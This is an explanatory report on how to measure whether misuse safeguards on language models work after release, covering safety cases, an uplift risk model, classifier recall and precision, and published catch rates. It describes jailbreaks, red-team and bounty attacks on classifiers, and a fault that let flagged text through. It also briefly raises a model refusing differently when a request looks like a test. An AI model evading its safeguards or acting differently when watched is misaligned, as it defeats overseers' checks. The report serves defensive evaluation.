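# Field metrics for misuse safeguards on language models: what to measure and what it proves

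## What do developers claim about misuse safeguards, and what would a field metric add?

A misuse safeguard is a measure an AI developer takes to stop users from getting harmful help from its model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, help with questions and tasks in most fields. The help they give a virology student or a network administrator can also help someone who wants to release a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers. Developers therefore train their models to refuse some requests, screen conversations with separate software and close the accounts of people who break the rules. They claim that these measures together keep the risk of serious harm low. A field metric is a quantity measured on the deployed system and its real users. It offers a way to check the developers' claim after release, when users rather than invited testers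 are probing the safeguards.

### The release decision and the claim behind it

Most of what makes a language model dangerous also makes it useful, and the large developers have settled on releasing such models with safeguards rather than withholding them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its paper *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member firm has published a framework for severe risks. The frameworks set capability thresholds, prescribe tests of whether a model has reached them, and call for extra safeguards once a model could otherwise enable serious harm.

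In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under such extra protection. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had neither established nor ruled out that the model had crossed this threshold, and that tests take longer to settle the matter as models get closer to it. The company therefore released the model with the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

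Anthropic's policy required the safeguards to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic interprets this as requiring it to identify the most likely paths from the model to a weapon and put significant obstacles on them. It rejects the stricter interpretation that the safeguards must be completely effective or guard every conceivable path. It also declines to set a numerical target for the risk, arguing that nobody can yet make confident quantitative statements about catastrophic harm by this route.

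Later claims have kept this form. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the document that reports the model's tests at release), Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks from deploying the model "remain low given our current mitigations". But in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, last updated in October 2026, the company also warns that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". The two statements are compatible because the system card's conclusion covers only current risk. Outsiders therefore need to recheck that conclusion repeatedly, but neither statement gives them a number to check it against.

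### One harmful request, layer by layer

A person with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a biological weapon might ask a model for the detailed procedure for one difficult step. Anthropic has described its layers of safeguards more fully than most developers, so its system is the example here.

The person opens an ordinary account. Anthropic tries to block fraudulent sign-ups, but it manually vets only organisations that want an exemption from some safeguards, for instance because the safeguards would interfere with their legitimate research. It checks that the organisation is genuine, has followed the usage policy and has sound information security. An ordinary customer doesn't go through this vetting and gets the model with every safeguard on.

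The request now reaches the model, which the developer has trained by rewarding it for declining plainly harmful tasks, so a blunt request will usually fail at this point. The person may then try a jailbreak, an unusual way of prompting that gets the model to comply despite its training. Either of two other models can also block the exchange. An input classifier screens the request, and an output classifier screens the answer as the model produces it. To build its classifiers, Anthropic listed prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses in between that might be legitimate but bear on the threat. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained language models to tell them apart. At launch these classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic did not design them to withhold single, commonly available facts.

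If a harmful answer gets past the real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, a slower analysis of stored conversations, may still find it. These monitors can be larger and more accurate than the classifiers because no user is waiting for them. But they run too late to stop the answer, and they can examine only what the company's retention and privacy rules allow it to keep. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes a method for cyber misuse and for models that operate a computer. Software summarizes individual interactions, then analyzes the summaries together to find accounts whose conduct seems harmful only in aggregate. When investigators see a pattern of violations, they can warn the user or, in severe cases, terminate the account.

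The last layer is finding and fixing jailbreaks. Anthropic pays outsiders who report them (a bug bounty) and hires firms to look for them on forums and black markets. Once it knows of a jailbreak, it can generate many variations and retrain the classifier to recognise that type of attack, which it expects to take days to weeks.

OpenAI lists similar safeguards for its 2026 model Astra: refusals learned in training, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with disruption of the threats it finds. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, divides safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards, such as refusals and classifiers, stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model. Access safeguards, such as bans, keep dangerous people out altogether. Maintenance safeguards,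 such as bounties and repairs, keep the other two working over time.

### Safety cases, pathways and jailbreaks

Developers who list their layers of safeguards still need to argue that those layers are sufficient. They can do this with a safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence that a system is safe enough in a given use. Engineers have long written safety cases for hazardous installations, and the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents a worked example for misuse safeguards that connects test results to an estimate of risk.

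Each case has to begin from a misuse pathway, a specific route from access to a model to a specific harm. In Anthropic's main pathway in 2025, a person without expert training finds a jailbreak on the open internet, uses it to get dozens of answers over weeks or months, and builds a weapon with this guidance. Anthropic claims that its safeguards together keep the risk from this pathway below a stated level. This claim depends on smaller ones, including that such jailbreaks are hard to find, that the company will notice one when it appears, and that it can fix the flaw quickly. Anthropic also lists other pathways, such as a jailbreak bought privately, stolen credentials from a customer exempted from safeguards, theft of the model itself, and harmless-looking questions whose answers are harmful when combined. Evidence about one pathway may be of very little use in assessing another.

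Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because of the length of the interaction. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours, but someone who needs dozens of answers would want a universal one. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently breaks through the safeguards across a wide variety of harmful queries. Many jailbreaks fall between narrow and universal. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a rating scale for cyber jailbreaks, and according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it scores scope from zero, for a method that works on one specific action or target, to three, for one that carries over to unrelated categories of attack without redesign. A jailbreak can open every topic and still yield vague or wrong answers, so Anthropic reserves the phrase "highly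 effective universal jailbreak" for a method that leaves most of the model's ability intact.

Anthropic did give a number in 2025 for publicly known jailbreaks of this kind. It expected them to be available on no more than one day in five to ten, a prediction about the deployed system that could turn out wrong.

A defeater is something that, if true, would undermine a claim in a safety case. Anthropic does not use the word, but it lists conditions that would weaken its argument. Useful help might take a much shorter conversation than it assumed, which would make narrow jailbreaks more dangerous. Black-market buyers might pay more for a jailbreak than the bounty does, giving finders a reason to sell in secret. The classifiers might perform differently across products. If Anthropic learns of a change that could materially weaken the argument, its responsible officer is to investigate and take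 corrective action within 30 days. The company's policy at the time also required it to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was within the accepted range. In the public, redacted version of the report, Anthropic responds to this requirement with a list of topics to watch and gives no threshold for any of them.

### Recall, precision and the rarity of misuse

Much of the evidence concerns classifiers, and understanding it requires only four terms. In an example with invented counts, a classifier screens a million requests, of which 100 are truly harmful.

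| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that set off an alarm, here 95 of 100, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that set off an alarm, here 9,999 of 999,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 95 of 10,094, or a little under 1%. The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful, here one in 10,000.

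So a classifier with 95% recall and a false positive rate of only 1% is wrong about 99 times in every 100 alarms. Nothing is broken. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones so heavily that a small fraction of them swamps the real cases. If *r* is recall, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In a laboratory test of the same classifier where half the requests are harmful, *b* rises to 0.5 and precision to about 99%. In the million requests above, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless requests for even half of the alarms to be correct. Precision on a test set is therefore almost no guide to precision in use, and when a safeguard blocks many requests, most of them can be harmless ones from students and researchers.

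False alarms can also lower recall. Each one annoys a legitimate user or takes up a reviewer's time, and the easiest way to get fewer of them is to make the classifier less sensitive, which lets more harmful requests through. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tracks both sides with a benchmark of 542 expert-written biology prompts, measuring the share of hazardous prompts that a model refuses and the share of benign prompts that it answers. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts in late October 2026 and answered only 37.3% of the benign ones. Many of the benign prompts are deliberately close to the boundary between benign and hazardous, so the second figure does not mean that the model turned away most ordinary questions about biology.

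### Three kinds of number

Developers' published figures about safeguards come from different sources. Some come from tests before release, such as the catch rate on prepared prompts or the hours that hired attackers needed to break in. Recall is easy to compute in these tests because the testers wrote the requests and know which are harmful. A field metric comes from the deployed system and its real users, whose requests aren't already labeled as harmful or harmless. Anthropic says, for example, that offline monitoring lets it assess how often harmful exchanges get past its real-time classifiers. An activity count, such as the number of accounts banned, records what the developer did but has no denominator. Published case studies also lack a denominator. Anthropic (2026) describes selected cases of misuse from December 2025 through August 2026, which show what some attackers tried but not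 how many similar attempts went undetected.

Tests before release are the most rigorous of these, but their results become less reliable after release, partly because attackers learn. Anthropic noted in 2025 that few models were yet protected by classifiers and that jailbreakers would probably develop techniques for getting past them. A released model can also face many more attempts than a test includes. A weakness that one attempt in 100,000 would expose has about a 3% chance of appearing in a test of 3,000 attempts, but should appear about ten times in a million. Claude has millions of users, though only a small fraction of them will be trying to break its safeguards.

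The safeguards change too, sometimes before release. Anthropic's largest public red-teaming exercise, in which outsiders attacked the system, tested earlier classifiers than the ones it deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller and had to meet a lower false positive rate, so the company warned that they might be less robust. Its bounties between April and September 2026 covered three generations of production classifiers. SecureBio has tracked such changes from outside by resending the same prompts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of the hazardous prompts to refusing 74%. The model itself had made the earlier refusals, but nearly all the later ones were blocks by the surrounding system. Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. Claude Opus 5.5's score on the benign prompts rose from 37.3% to 56.7% within a week while its refusals of hazardous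 ones barely changed, which looks like an improvement. These reruns measure the live system, but with scripted prompts rather than real use, so they fall between a release test and a field metric.

New products and forms of access are the remaining problem, because testing a classifier provides no information about traffic it doesn't run on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers covered none of the traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The classifiers could have passed every test during those eleven months despite this gap in coverage.

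Field metrics avoid some of these problems, but not every field metric is informative. If attackers in the table's example learned a new method, and the classifier caught 50 of the 100 harmful requests instead of 95, total alarms would fall from 10,094 to 10,049. That change is less than half a percent, too small to notice among normal daily variation. Reviewers who checked every alarm would confirm 50 real cases instead of 95, and might conclude that fewer people were attempting misuse. The number of bans might not change at all if the company was banning only the most blatant offenders. Recall would have dropped by nearly half, but no one could see the drop without knowing about the 50 harmful requests that raised no alarm. A published figure therefore supports a safeguard claim only if the figure would look different were the claim false.

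## How is a safeguard claim turned into something measurable?

Nobody can measure a safeguard claim directly, because the harm it concerns is so rare. Even if a model's safeguards didn't work, a year would very probably pass without a biological attack, so such a year is little evidence that they do. To test the claim, testers have to split it into smaller claims that would fail sooner and more visibly.

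*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns a safeguard claim into something measurable for an imaginary developer. It is the worked example promoted by the AI Security Institute, where several of its authors work. It covers tests more than live traffic, but its argument is detailed enough that one can ask, for each part, what would look different in the field if that part were wrong.

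### The claims

The top claim, C0, is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk of some class of harm above a threshold. Risk here means expected harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year. Three claims support C0.

C1 is that the assistant can push the risk over the threshold only by helping novices along one pathway. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. C2 is that the risk along this pathway stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards remain in place and the developer follows its procedures. C3 is that the safeguards remain in place and keep working for as long as the model is available.

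Most of the argument is in C2. It requires the developer to correct a deployment within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold (C2.1). The developer's evaluations must give a cautious upper bound on the risk one month ahead (C2.2), and that bound must currently be below the threshold (C2.3). C2.2 depends on many further conditions. The test requests must resemble what attackers would ask, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than the live ones. The people paid to attack the system must be at least as able and motivated as real novices. The model must behave the same way in tests as in use. Separate tests of bans and repairs must also be cautious, as must the calculation that estimates risk from the results.

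Clymer and colleagues support some of these claims better than others. To show that the attackers are skilled, they describe concrete measures, such as hiring on technical credentials and paying large sums for success. They rely on expert assessment alone to show that the test requests are representative. For C3, they cite the developer's own procedures and add that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. This argument omits the possibility that the developer switches a safeguard off by mistake, as happened with Anthropic's contractor traffic.

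### The uplift model

The numbers come from a test in which experts write a set of harmful requests that covers the pathway, and a red team (hired attackers) tries to get the model to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. The developer records how many requests each attacker has gotten answered over time, and an uplift model converts this record into expected harm.

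The model compares the world with no assistant on offer ("none"), with an assistant that answers everything ("unguarded"), and with the same assistant behind its safeguards ("guarded"). The risk *R* is the expected harm per year:

*R*(none) = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(none, *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R*(guarded) = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(guarded, *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year, *D* is the expected damage from each success, and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time *t* on it. The distribution *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist, so the integral gives the average chance of success across all attempts. The uplift *U* is *R*(guarded) − *R*(none), the harm that the assistant adds to what people could have done without it.

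At least one copy of the paper has the unguarded curve in the equation for *R*(none), which must be a mistake. The paper defines a separate success probability for the world without an assistant, and the text describes this step as estimating the risk with no assistant deployed. If the equation used the unguarded curve, *U* could never be positive, because safeguards don't make an attacker more likely to succeed, so every model would pass.

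Experts estimate *a*, *D*, *f*(*t*) and the curve for the world without an assistant. They draw on tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate the unguarded curve. The guarded curve then follows from

*p*(guarded, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unguarded, *r*/*Q*).

*Q* is the number of hazardous requests a novice makes per week with the unguarded model, so making *r* of them takes *r*/*Q* weeks. *E*(*r*) is the extra time the novice spends evading the safeguards to get those *r* answers. A person with the guarded model therefore takes longer to reach the same chance of success. The safeguards shift the curve to the right, and more people give up before they make any progress.

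Some invented figures show the size of the effect. Suppose there are five attempts a year, each lasting 20 weeks, and a success does $1 billion of damage. Without an assistant 1% of attempts succeed, for an expected $50 million a year. With the unguarded model 5% succeed, for $250 million. Novices make ten requests a week, so each takes a tenth of a week, and evading the safeguards adds another tenth. Twenty weeks with the guarded model then yield 100 answers, which the unguarded model would have given in ten weeks. If ten unguarded weeks give a 2% chance of success, the risk with safeguards is $100 million. The uplift falls from $200 million to $50 million. (In the full model *E*(*r*) varies between attackers, and the example uses a single value.)

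*E*(*r*) is the only one of these inputs that depends on how well the safeguards work, so it most needs checking after release. It is directly affected by the classifier's recall, the share *c* of harmful attempts it catches. If each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, a person fails *c*/(1 − *c*) times on average before getting an answer. That is 19 failures at 95% recall and one at 50%. If each failure takes half an hour, this drop in recall cuts the average time spent on failed attempts from nine and a half hours per answer to half an hour.

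Real attempts aren't independent, though. Someone who has found a universal jailbreak can reuse it to get more answers with almost no extra effort, so a developer has to track universal jailbreaks separately from the average catch rate. An access route with no safeguards has an *E*(*r*) of zero, however high recall is on other routes. Because an attacker needs only the easiest route, averaging over routes would hide this weakness.

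The model makes six assumptions, "some of which are false", as Clymer and colleagues put it without specifying which:

- Nobody succeeds in less than the two weeks that define an attempt.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded model.
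- Novices want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

According to the paper, a developer can make all six assumptions conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. Several look unrealistic. A public jailbreak helps every attacker at once, so attempts aren't independent, and a capable assistant may attract people who would never otherwise have tried. Under the assumption about identical requests, if evasion takes long enough, the equation gives a person with the guarded model a lower chance of success than a person with no assistant, so the uplift becomes negative. In reality, that person would switch to books and search engines. So *p*(guarded, *t*) needs a floor at *p*(none, *t*), and without one the risk model isn't conservative.

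Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but still think it is better than no model. That seems right because the equations show which quantities affect the risk and whether each one raises or lowers it, although the paper emphasises a different reason. The final dollar figure deserves little trust.

### From sub-claims to readings

Engineers of self-driving vehicles already attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the claims in a safety case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires this. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the indicators are needed because complex software, frequent updates and unforeseen changes in the surroundings can invalidate a safety case after release. Language models have the same problems, and they also have users who are trying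 to make them fail.

Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument. In their example, a camera misses 1% of objects. Whether that is good enough depends on the vehicle's other sensors, so the miss rate isn't an indicator until someone has worked out how low it has to be. Similarly, a classifier's 95% catch rate isn't an indicator until someone has worked out how high it has to be, given the other safeguards.

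A threshold also determines how to interpret a single failure. If a safety case allows for one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, an incident in one car doesn't refute it, and engineers have to look at the record of the whole fleet. Likewise, a single public jailbreak doesn't refute Anthropic's 2025 forecast, which allowed for such jailbreaks on one day in five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. This forecast comes closer than anything else in that report to Koopman and Kane's definition.

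The other source of the approach is the AI Security Institute, whose five principles for evaluating safeguards Clymer and colleagues follow step by step. A developer should:

1. state what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions;
2. describe the safeguards it plans to use;
3. document evidence that they are sufficient, partly by having third parties gather or assess it;
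4. plan regular reassessment;
5. decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim.

Field metrics belong mainly to the fourth step, but they depend on how the first step words the requirement. "The safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks" is a requirement that the developer can fail to meet. If the wording is instead "Users may not carry out cyberattacks", it is a rule for users, and a user breaking it shows nothing about the safeguards.

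The table below applies this reasoning to the claims of Clymer and colleagues, who support most of them with red-team tests and expert judgement. The field quantities are therefore additions to their argument.

| Claim | Field quantity | Reading that would contradict the claim |
|---|---|---|
| C1: the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one pathway | Share of confirmed serious misuse that follows this pathway | Confirmed cases of serious help along another pathway |
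| C2.1: the developer corrects a rising risk within a month | Days from discovering a jailbreak to a fix that passes a retest | More than a month, with access left open |
| C2.2.1.2: the test requests resemble attackers' requests | Share of confirmed harmful requests in live traffic that fit a category in the test set | Many that fit no category |
| C2.2.1.3: the tested safeguards are no stronger than the live ones | Share of identical test requests that each live product blocks | A live product that blocks clearly fewer than the test system did |
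| C2.2.1.4: the red team is at least as able as novices | Hours that outsiders needed for the jailbreaks they report or publish | Unskilled outsiders who are faster than the red team |
| C2.2.1.5: the model behaves in tests as it does in use | Refusal rates on matched requests, some recognisable as tests and some sent from ordinary accounts | More refusals when the request looks like a test |
| C2.2.2: tests of bans and repairs don't overstate their effect | Time until a banned user is active again on a new account | Users who return sooner than the test assumed |
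| C2.2.3 and C2.2.4: the uplift model errs on the high side | Confirmed attempts per year and the time people put into them | More attempts, or longer ones, than the model assumed |
| C2.3: the estimated risk is below the threshold | The estimate, recalculated with the latest field inputs | An estimate above the threshold |
| C3: the safeguards stay in place | Share of traffic on each access route with each safeguard running | A route open to attackers with a safeguard switched off |

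Some of these quantities are much harder to obtain than others. For C3, the developer can count every request using only its own server records. Attempts are the hardest to count, because the developer can confirm only those it finds. A high count of confirmed attempts would therefore contradict the uplift model's assumptions, but a low count would hardly support them. The month in C2.1 begins when the developer notices the problem, so a jailbreak that nobody notices can stay usable indefinitely without contradicting the claim.

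### What Anthropic undertook to watch

In May 2025, Anthropic listed seven assumptions behind its own argument and said it would monitor them. It set the 30-day deadline for corrective action and promised to reassess the whole argument at least once a year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, contains a revised list.

| Assumption about | Monitoring planned in May 2025 | Monitoring described in February 2026 |
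|---|---|---|
| The threat: how long an attacker needs the model, how many might try, how complex the pathway is | Consider significant changes | The same |
| Safeguards still in place | Inventory of models across products, to check classifiers, access controls, offline monitoring and rapid response | Periodic inventory, checked against the report's current safeguards |
| Consistency across products | Ongoing testing | Identical test prompts sent regularly to Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and Anthropic's own platform |
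| Public availability of effective universal jailbreaks | Bug bounty and threat intelligence | The same |
| Access controls | Reports of leaked credentials, above all from exempted organisations | The same |
| Classifiers covering every area of concern | Expert consultation and monitoring of usage patterns | Expert consultation and internal evaluations |
| Bounty payments high enough to attract finders | Black-market prices and the number of active red-teamers | The same |

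The check across products became much more specific, and a failure would be easy to recognise. Two other changes reduced the role of live traffic. Internal evaluations replaced usage patterns as a way to find gaps in what the classifiers cover. Anthropic also "de-emphasized" offline monitoring for these weapons risks, saying it had not found the measure actionable enough to prioritise. In May 2025 the company had presented offline monitoring as a possible way to find jailbreaks in use and measure how often people discover them. The February list omits the 30-day deadline and still sets no threshold for any of the seven items.

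Anthropic compared its jailbreak forecast with experience. In February it knew of no public jailbreaks since May 2025, which fits the forecast. It added that its threat-intelligence vendors had found none in private forums either, but that they might have failed to get into the right ones.

Anthropic's second risk report, in August 2026, reversed part of the February assessment. According to The Next Web, the company wrote that in February it had not considered its human feedback platforms a risk surface, and it raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. An inventory covers only the products listed on it, and test prompts check only the platforms they are sent to. In February, the prompts went to three platforms while the contractors' platforms were running without the biological-weapons classifiers.

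### How far a reading should change anyone's mind

For any metric, the likelihood ratio measures how strongly a reading supports or undermines a claim. It is the estimated probability of the reading if the claim is true, divided by the estimated probability of the same reading if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's prior odds by this ratio gives its updated odds, so a ratio near 1 barely changes them.

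In an invented example, a developer reports that its classifiers flagged fewer requests this quarter than last. The count may have fallen because the safeguards work and discouraged attackers went elsewhere, or because the safeguards are failing and attackers have learned to avoid being flagged. If the probability of a fall is 0.6 when the safeguards work and 0.5 when they are failing, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. Someone who was 50% confident that the safeguards work would move to about 55% after seeing the fall. Had the count not fallen, they would have moved to about 44%.

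Now suppose that outside testers use ordinary accounts to send harmful-looking requests in live traffic, without telling the people who run the classifiers, and the safeguards catch nearly all of them. If this result has a probability of 0.9 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, the ratio is 9, and the same person should move from 50% to 90%. After a bad result, they should have dropped to 10%. A sceptic who began at 20% should move to 69% after the good result, but only to 23% after the fall in flagged requests.

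About twelve independent readings with a ratio of 1.2 would equal one with a ratio of 9. Twelve monthly counts from the same classifier aren't independent, because whatever distorts one month's count is likely to distort the next.

A test of 40 seeded requests is large enough to give probabilities such as 0.9 and 0.1. A safeguard with a true recall of 95% will catch at least 36 of the 40 about 95% of the time, while one with a true recall of 80% will do so about 8% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the seeded requests are as hard to catch as real ones. If the testers send only blunt requests that almost any classifier would stop, a failing safeguard might pass with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.1, and the ratio between a working safeguard's chance of passing and a failing one's falls from 9 to about 1.1.

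All these probabilities are judgements, and a developer will tend to make more favourable ones than its critics. Writing them down at least shows where the two sides disagree. It helps most if they do this before they know the result, since almost any result can seem to fit a claim afterwards.

### What separates a true claim from a false one

The two probabilities can differ much only if the metric has a denominator, is independent of the safeguard it is used to evaluate, matches the misuse pathway, and can be read early enough to act on.

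Without a denominator, a count of confirmed harmful requests depends on both how well the safeguard works and how many harmful requests arrive. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests arrive and the classifier catches 95% of them, so reviewers confirm 950. If the classifier later catches only 50% of 1,900 harmful requests, reviewers again confirm 950, and the count doesn't show that the safeguard got worse. Seeded tests avoid this problem because the testers know how many requests they sent.

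Independence matters because the fault that disables a safeguard can also disable the record of its failures. In an extreme case at Anthropic, a single internal setting turned off both blocking by the biological-weapons classifiers and logging of their alerts for contractor traffic, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. The log for that traffic was empty, as it would have been if no contractor had asked a harmful question.

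More often the dependence is partial. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a monitor at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. It flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%. But the stronger classifier also misses some harmful conversations. If it caught 60 of every 100, and the new monitor caught 78% of those 60 and none of the other 40, the monitor's recall would be about 47%. The paper also reports that since June 2026 the monitor has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This finding is more useful for judging those other methods, because it shows directly that they were missing misuse.

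The metric must also match the claim on the attacker, the kind of harm and the access route. Clymer and colleagues built their case around novices who need many answers over weeks, and they warn that it is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm. A metric suited to the slow pathway, such as the hours needed to find a universal jailbreak, may therefore be weak evidence of protection against a cyberattack that takes one afternoon. Bans for fraud provide no evidence about safeguards against biological weapons. A perfect score for the classifiers on Amazon's cloud does not show whether they are running anywhere else.

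How quickly a developer must respond also depends on the pathway to harm. Clymer and colleagues allow their hypothetical developer a month because, in their simulation, a sudden universal jailbreak takes longer than that to push the risk over the threshold. They leave harms that arrive faster as an open problem. After Anthropic discovered the contractor gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 screen the stored conversations. Clubic reports that outside reviewers found no clearly worrying misuse in the ones it flagged. This is evidence about what happened, based on a known number of conversations and a working classifier. But some of the conversations were almost a year old by then, so if the reviewers had found someone building a weapon, it could have been too late to intervene.

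Koopman and Kane accept that some violations will show up only in retrospect, in fleet-wide records. These late measurements are still worth collecting alongside faster ones because they can correct the safety case. Outsiders usually see even the faster measurements late. Anthropic, for example, plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, so a misuse attempt lasting several weeks could begin and end before any figure about that period becomes public.

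## What do published classifier catch rates measure?

Before releasing a model, developers test its classifiers on harmful prompts, and some publish the share caught, which is recall on a test set. How well this catch rate reflects performance against real misuse depends on who wrote the prompts, what the testers counted as one attempt, and whether anyone was trying to evade those particular classifiers.

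### The published rates

Anthropic and its researchers published all the rates in the table below. Most come from the company's May 2025 safeguards report. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) presented the method behind the classifiers in that report. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) described a successor that uses less compute and guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. It includes a probe, a very small classifier that runs on the guarded model's internal activity instead of its text.

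The newest catch rate is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Fable 5 is available to the public and has extra classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, while a small number of vetted partners get Mythos 5 without the relevant safeguards. The rate comes from ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build working exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

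| Source | Test set | Unit | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | WMDP, questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge | Prompt or sampled answer | None | 64.6% blocked |
| Same | VCT, a virology test | Same | None | 72.3% blocked |
| Same | Prompts from an internal trial about planning an attack | Same | Trial participants | 100% blocked |
| Same | About 10,000 disguised versions of 25 biology questions | Same | Known jailbreak methods | 99.7% blocked |
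| Same | Successful attacks from a bug bounty | Same | People attacking an early version | 98.3% blocked (previous system: 93.1%) |
| Sharma and colleagues | 5,681 attempts at ten chemical-weapons questions | Attempt | Automated, with methods kept out of training | Over 95% blocked (without classifiers: 14%) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming | Request with its answer | People whose attacks the classifiers had not trained on | About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe |
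| Anthropic, June 2026 | ExploitBench | Episode of up to 300 turns | None | 407 of 410 flagged |

The two lowest catch rates, on WMDP and VCT, are less alarming than they look because both sets leave out the questions most directly useful for a weapon, which would be dangerous to publish. Anthropic therefore did not expect to block all of either set, and a classifier that did would turn away many ordinary virologists. But the company did not say what share the classifier should block. It could have explained a result of 50% or 80% about as easily, so these two rates provide almost no evidence for or against the safeguard claim.

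The prompts from the internal trial are closer to the misuse pathway, since they concerned an attack that Anthropic worries about. All ten thousand came from 25 questions that the company classed as harmful. Testers applied known jailbreak methods to these questions and dropped any version too complex for a model without safeguards to answer. The 99.7% is therefore better evidence of how the classifier handles different jailbreak methods than of how it handles different harmful subjects.

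The new classifiers missed 1.7% of the bounty attacks, compared with 6.9% for the previous system. This is a real improvement, and the test set was hard because Anthropic kept only attacks that had drawn at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. However, the attackers had been working on an early version, and nobody in this test was attacking the classifiers that caught 98.3%.

### What counts as a catch

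In the May 2025 tests, blocking either the prompt or the sampled answer counted as a catch. Other tests report an attack success rate, and subtracting that from 100% doesn't give recall.

Sharma and colleagues sent a random tenth of the prompts from a red-teaming exercise to several versions of the system. About 16% drew a harmful answer from a model with no safety training, and about 14% from a model trained to refuse. Adding an input classifier reduced the figure to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore stopped roughly 13.5 of every 14 attacks that worked on the refusal-trained model, or 96%, which is the figure to compare with recall. The full system stopped 99.5% of all the attacks, but that figure includes the 84% that failed even against the model with no safety training, probably because the red-teamers had altered their questions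 so much to get past the classifiers. Using 99.5% as the catch rate would understate the classifiers' miss rate by a factor of about seven.

Testers also use different thresholds for how much an answer must contain to count as harmful. For the bounty attacks, Anthropic required half the detail of an unguarded answer. For their 5,681 attempts, Sharma and colleagues required only a quarter of the topics in such an answer, including at least two distinct harmful ones. Changing the threshold can raise or lower the catch rate even when the classifier stays the same.

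Even a correct flag may fail to stop the answer. During the red-teaming, a fault in the deployment let participants receive up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) after the output classifier had flagged the text. One report that appeared to show a universal jailbreak depended on this fault. Because the classifier had still flagged the text, the fault would not have changed its catch rate. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as stopped if a classifier flags it at any point in the answer, and they warn that this may understate how many attacks succeed.

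The ExploitBench episode is the longest unit in the table. Anthropic tested each of the 41 flaws ten times, and the safeguards flagged 99.3% of the episodes, after 27 turns on average. The task openly asks for an exploit, so the result shows that the classifiers eventually detect undisguised exploit work. It doesn't show how much useful work a model can do before the flag. If the model has spent those turns reading code, a late flag does little harm. If it has already worked out how to exploit the flaw, the attacker has gained something even though the episode counts as caught.

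### Why the rate does not carry over to real use

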